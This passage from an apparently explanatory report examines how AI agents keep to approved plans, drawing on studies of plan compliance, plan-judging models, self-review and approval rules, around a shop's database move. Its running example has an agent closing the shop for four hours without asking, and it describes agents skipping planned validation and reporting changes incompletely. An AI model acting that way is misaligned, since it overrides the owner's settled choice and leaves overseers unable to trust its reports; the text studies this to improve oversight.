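For the shop, suppose the repair costs $300 and replaces one action with another, which counts as two changes (one removal and one addition). Turning Plan A into Plan B costs $20 in computing and takes six changes (three removals and three additions). The agent should repair if 300 + 2*σ* < 20 + 6*σ*, or *σ* > $70.

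These figures leave out the four hours offline. The agent could count those hours against the new plan, but it would again need to know what an hour is worth. Without that number, an agent is penalized more for rewriting four harmless steps (eight changes) than for closing the shop. The number of changes helps predict how much a colleague would have to reread, but it can't identify the one change that the owner would have refused. Tewari checked the theory with numerical calculations and did not test it on users.

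### How closely agents follow a fixed workflow

In their bug-repair study, Liu and colleagues examined in detail how agents follow plans. They ran SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, mainly on 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports. They repeated the work on SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection that the models are less likely to have seen in training, and compared results on 31 of its problems.

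Liu and colleagues tested eight versions of a plan, a fixed workflow in the agent's standing instructions that no user had approved.

| Version of the plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| Standard: find the code, reproduce the bug, patch, validate | Devstral-small kept to the order, while the other models often skipped reproduction |
| No plan | All four models solved fewer problems |
| Reproduction removed | All four solved fewer |
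| Validation removed | GPT-5 mini did much worse, DeepSeek-V3 only slightly |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | DeepSeek-V3 did worse, while GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small changed little |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little effect, except on DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch moved before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 went from 191 solved problems to 196, while GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did moderately worse |
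| Standard plan repeated every five steps | All four solved more |

DeepSeek-R1 often failed in the altered versions because it wrote its commands in the wrong format, so its results are little help in judging its planning. The gain for DeepSeek-V3 from patching first disappeared once the researchers allowed for random variation between runs.

To measure compliance, they combined three fractions. One is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at all, and another is the share it started in the right order. The last falls below 1 if the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't include. The overall score is the cube root of their product. An agent that finds the code and patches it, skipping reproduction and validation, gets

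(0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

The agents followed the plan selectively. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easier bugs and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. Devstral-small often reproduced the bug before patching it, even when the plan reversed that order. Average compliance was 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro.

Departing from the plan was sometimes good judgment. Each model consistently solved between four and 16 problems only without the plan, typically because with the plan it wrote a faulty reproduction test and kept trying to satisfy it. Liu and colleagues therefore advise against trying to maximise compliance. But reproducing the bug and validating the fix take time and make the fix safer, so an agent that skips these steps changes the tradeoff between speed and safety. A user who approved the plan because it included those tests would want to know that the agent had skipped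 them.

Compliance with an approved plan could be higher or lower than with these workflows. The agent usually writes the plan for the task at hand, so it may better fit how the model tends to work. But the plan may also be much longer than four phases, which gives the agent more steps to miss.

#### A high score for the wrong plan

The compliance score has a more basic limitation for judging tradeoffs. Suppose the agent carries out all six steps of Plan A in order, including an attempt at synchronisation, and closes the site along the way. The closure adds one kind of work to the six in the plan, so the last fraction is 6/7 and the others are 1. The score is

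(1 × 1 × 6/7)^(1/3) ≈ 0.95.

An agent that never closed the site but added a harmless check of the disk space would get the same 0.95.

Model judges that read the whole record of a run could do better if their instructions cover the point. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses one judge to score the quality of a plan and another to score whether the agent followed it. The paper's judges together found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked in a set of test runs. When an agent replans, the first judge checks whether the new plan deals with whatever caused the change, and the second compares the agent's actions with the new steps. Closing the site deals with the failed synchronisation, and the agent then follows its new plan exactly, so it could score well with both judges. Neither judge has instructions to compare the new plan with what the user agreed to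 give up.

### Does a stated priority hold?

Liu and colleagues suspect that a plan loses influence as the record of the work grows. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for this effect by removing the conversation in which the agent had made its plan, keeping its past actions and observations fixed, and measuring how much the model's internal state changed. With Llama-3.1-70B on simulated household tasks, the change was 4.1 times smaller at the second action after planning than at the first. This gives some support to repeating the plan during long tasks, as Liu and colleagues did, but it doesn't prove that the agent has abandoned the plan, since its first actions may already reflect it.

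It also matters whether the agent repeats a step or a goal. A reminder to "synchronise the changes" is little use once synchronisation has failed. The agent should still "keep the site open", but Plan A's six steps don't state that as a goal.

*The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) tested how strongly such a priority affects an agent. In each customer service or office task, the agent had two useful things to look up and could start with either. It received one of two plans that differed only in which came first, or no plan. For a hotel search, one plan put ratings first and the other put prices first. The researchers recorded 8,600 short "decision windows", which ended when the agent looked something up or stopped, and 1,080 runs of complete tasks.

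| Experiment | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite priorities, 160 tasks, two models | 3,200 windows | Switching the priority changed how often the agent chose an item first by 60 to 99 percentage points |
| Account list in normal and reversed order, 40 tasks, three models | 2,160 windows | Without a plan, reversing the list changed the choice by 63 to 98 points, while the effect of a stated priority stayed at 97 to 100 |
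| Single sentences and full plans, 60 starting points, three models | 3,240 windows | In retail and airline tasks, one sentence about priority had an effect of 87 to 100 points |
| Complete tasks, 40 tasks, three models | 1,080 full runs | Success was between 19 points lower and 8 points higher than without a plan |

The "trap" in the title is judging a plan's influence only by removing the plan. In the retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna looked up item A first in 90.9% of windows when the plan put A first, in 84.9% without a plan, and in 0.3% with the opposite plan. The model was following the plan, but removing it lowered the rate by only six points because the model usually looked up A first anyway.

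The same mistake is possible with an approved plan. If the owner approves Plan B and the agent closes the site, the agent may be respecting the decision or acting out of habit. The owner could find out which only by approving Plan A. For the same reason, an agent's good record with plans it likes is weak evidence that it will keep to one it doesn't.

The account-list experiment suggests how an agent may make choices that a plan leaves open. With no plan, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the first retail record in 96.7% of windows, but never chose that record after the researchers moved it to the end. An arbitrary detail such as list order can therefore determine a choice that neither the owner nor the agent has considered. A sentence in the plan nearly eliminated this effect.

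That is a strong result for a measure that takes little effort, but the agents' task was easy. The plan stayed in view, the lookups didn't change any records, and following one priority was no harder than following the other. The shop's agent, by contrast, has to keep the site open when its method for doing so has failed. The full runs don't show whether an agent keeps to its priority in such conditions, because Li and colleagues measured only its first choice and final success. None of the differences in success on the retail and airline tasks was clearly distinguishable from zero.

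The study also relies on models' judgments. GPT-5.4 mini prepared and reviewed the plans for the later experiments, played the customer in the full retail and airline runs, and assessed some of the outcomes. Its errors in one role could therefore match its errors in another. This affects the main finding less, because fixed rules determined which item the agent had looked up first.

### Reviewing ambiguities, adjustments and results

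An agent could also check for changed or unsettled tradeoffs as it works. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, added three reviews to Codex for this purpose. Before carrying out a plan, the agent looks for important choices that neither the plan nor the user has settled. It then compares what it did with the plan and considers whether any change needs further tests, an explanation or the user's approval. Before reporting, it checks whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

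The researchers tried this on five research tasks adapted from documented problems. Codex did each task once with the reviews and once without them.

One task was to choose the threshold for a program that sorts items into categories. A threshold of 0.5 gave 70% accuracy and found every target item, while 0.7 gave 80% accuracy but found only a third of them. The plan mentioned both measures without ranking them. Without the reviews, Codex favoured accuracy, chose 0.7 and explained the choice afterwards, whereas with them it asked the user before choosing. The user also preferred accuracy, so the review apparently didn't change the priority, but a user screening for a dangerous fault would probably have answered differently.

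Something similar to the failed synchronisation happened in another task. Codex was comparing a new search method with saved results on 24 problems when its method for running them in parallel failed, so it ran them one after another instead. This changed how the program generated random numbers, so the comparison was no longer fair. Without the reviews, Codex reported the switch but not its effect on the comparison. With the reviews, it restored the original random settings and ran the test again. The new method still won under the fair comparison.

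Reporting a change is therefore less useful than reporting its effect on the plan. For example, "I used maintenance mode after synchronisation failed" is accurate, but a busy owner could read it without realising that the shop had been closed for four hours.

In all five cases, Codex disclosed the central problem only when it used the reviews. The researchers ran each case once with the reviews and once without, so some of the differences could be chance, and they had picked problems that the reviews were meant to catch. The review of adjustments would also come too late for the shop. Unless the agent pauses earlier, this review starts when the agent is about to end its response, and by then the site has been closed and reopened.

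#### How well models recognise a decision that matters

Sun and colleagues also tested eight models on a larger benchmark. It has 100 tasks whose descriptions omit requirements, 100 programs with altered behaviour that still pass their existing tests, and 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. For the coding sessions, each model saw only what happened before the objection and had to identify the decision that the user should have confirmed.

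Seven of the eight models matched the user's actual objection more closely when they received the evidence grouped by activity than when they read the original record. Even so, the best score was only 0.52 out of 1. Two other models graded the answers, so small differences between scores don't mean much.

Every session in that test contained a decision worth raising. Another test mixed 50 such sessions with 50 that needed no question, and three models had to tell them apart using the grouped evidence.

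| Model | Flagged when a question was needed | Flagged when none was needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged almost everything. GLM-5.3 was much more selective but missed nearly half of the sessions that mattered. In the real-session failures the researchers examined, the model's input always contained the relevant evidence, but the model either didn't identify the decision as important or described it incompletely. Reviewers can similarly read "maintenance mode" without thinking of lost orders.

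### When should the agent ask again?

The owner can require new approval for every change, for changes the agent considers material, or when the agent is about to cross a limit they agreed on in advance. To compare these rules, suppose the database move involves 20 changes: 17 repairs, two open choices and the closure. The table uses the rates for GLM-5.3, which are for whole coding sessions, so applying them to single changes is only an illustration.

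| Rule | Requests | Is the owner asked about the closure? |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | 20 | Yes, among 19 other requests |
| Changes the agent considers material | About 4 | In 54% of cases |
| A limit of 10 minutes of downtime | 1 | Yes, if something reliable measures or predicts the downtime |

#### At every change

This rule requires the least judgment from the agent. Magentic-UI comes close, since it asks for approval whenever it writes a new plan. If each request takes the owner two minutes, 20 requests take 40 minutes. The waiting is probably worse, because an owner who needs half an hour to see each message would delay the move by ten hours while the company pays for two databases.

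The owner may also stop reading the approval requests. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, and a request to close the site could arrive after a dozen requests to correct a script. The rule would then produce a record of consent to a request the owner had barely considered.

Asking at every change also requires defining what counts as a change. Running the same command again after a network error presumably doesn't, but running it with a longer time limit might. This approach makes most sense for short plans with few expected surprises, or for work where almost any departure from the plan could be dangerous.

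#### When the agent considers the change material

Here the agent flags about 16% of the 17 repairs and 54% of the three changes that matter, which comes to 2.7 + 1.6 = 4.3 requests. The owner can give each of them some thought. But in 46% of cases the agent closes the site without asking. Compared with a $300 repair, the closure costs a shop that loses $1,000 an hour an extra $3,700, so the average loss from these misses is

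0.46 × $3,700 ≈ $1,700.

With the rates for GPT-5.6 Luna, the owner would get about 17 requests, which is close to asking at every change.

The agent is also judging its own decision. It closed the site because that seemed a sensible way to finish, and the same reasoning makes the closure seem routine. Even without intending to deceive, an agent that has spent hours on the move may describe the closure as "completing the copy safely", which is true but doesn't mention that the site was closed.

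A separate model might avoid some of this, since it didn't make the earlier decision. It would need instructions to look for changed tradeoffs, and it could share the agent's assumptions, especially if the same company trained both.

This rule can catch problems nobody foresaw. The owner is unlikely to have set a limit for malformed email addresses, but an agent about to drop 200 customers from the database might well stop and ask.

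#### When the agent would cross an agreed limit

Under a limit such as "no more than 10 minutes of downtime", the agent can repair the synchronisation repeatedly without asking, but it has to ask before closing the site for four hours. The owner gets only one request, about the long downtime they chose Plan A to avoid.

Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for permissions and budgets. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), one approved decision can cover several actions, and the agent should make a separate request when it needs more access than the user granted. That request should explain what the extra access would allow and whether a less intrusive option exists. In *ADF-EA* (2026), a system that controls when an agent may act, the agent can revise its proposal as conditions change, but it must stay within what remains of its budgets.

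Limits need careful wording. If a 10-minute limit applies to each closure, the agent could close the site 20 times for nine minutes each and keep it offline for three hours. If the limit covers only the site being unreachable, the agent could leave the pages up and switch off the checkout. "Customers must be able to place orders, except for 10 minutes in total" is better on both counts.

Something other than the agent should measure the downtime, such as a monitor that places a test order every minute. Otherwise the owner again depends on the agent's account of its own work. But the monitor can only detect downtime that has already begun. Ten minutes into a four-hour copy, the agent has finished about 4% of it, the downtime has cost about $167 at $1,000 an hour, and the shop stays closed while the owner decides. The agent should therefore estimate the downtime before it starts and ask the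 owner if the estimate is over the limit. The monitor is a backup in case the estimate is wrong, and it should reopen the site automatically if that is safe.

The main weakness is that the owner has to think of the limit, as with the non-goals that some developers write into their plans. The agent can help by proposing limits along with the plan, based on what the plan is supposed to protect, which here is uptime, the budget and the records. The owner reviewing Plan A would then also confirm "no more than 10 minutes offline, $1,500 in total, and no records left out". The limit on records would also cover the malformed addresses, and the spending limit would catch the series of $100 repairs.

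A limit seems clearly better than the agent's judgment for a tradeoff the owner has already settled. It doesn't depend on the agent recognising that the closure matters, and it doesn't interfere with routine repairs. The agent still has to use its judgment for whatever the limits don't cover. Also requiring approval for every change adds little unless the plan is short.

### What the new request should include

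A request that reads "Synchronisation failed. Close the site and continue?" puts the owner back in the position of someone who sees only Plan B. The agent should remind the owner of the original choice and describe what each alternative would now involve: "You chose to keep the site open. Fixing the synchronisation will cost about $300 and delay the move by a day. Closing the site will take four hours. We can also stay on the old database for now." The owner can then revise the remaining steps based on the results so far, as scientists did with Cocoa.

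The agent can ask some of these questions during planning. Synchronisation is the riskiest step in Plan A, so the agent could ask what it should do if that step fails. If the owner answers "try for a day, then close the site on Sunday night", they have approved the fallback along with the plan, and the agent won't have to wake anyone up if synchronisation fails.

Owners will also miss messages, so the plan needs a safe default for when they don't reply. In Plan A, customers use the old database until the switch in step five. Before then, the agent can wait, although both systems will have to run for longer. After the switch, waiting could mean that new orders go into a database with missing records. The agent should therefore settle any doubts about the synchronisation before step five.
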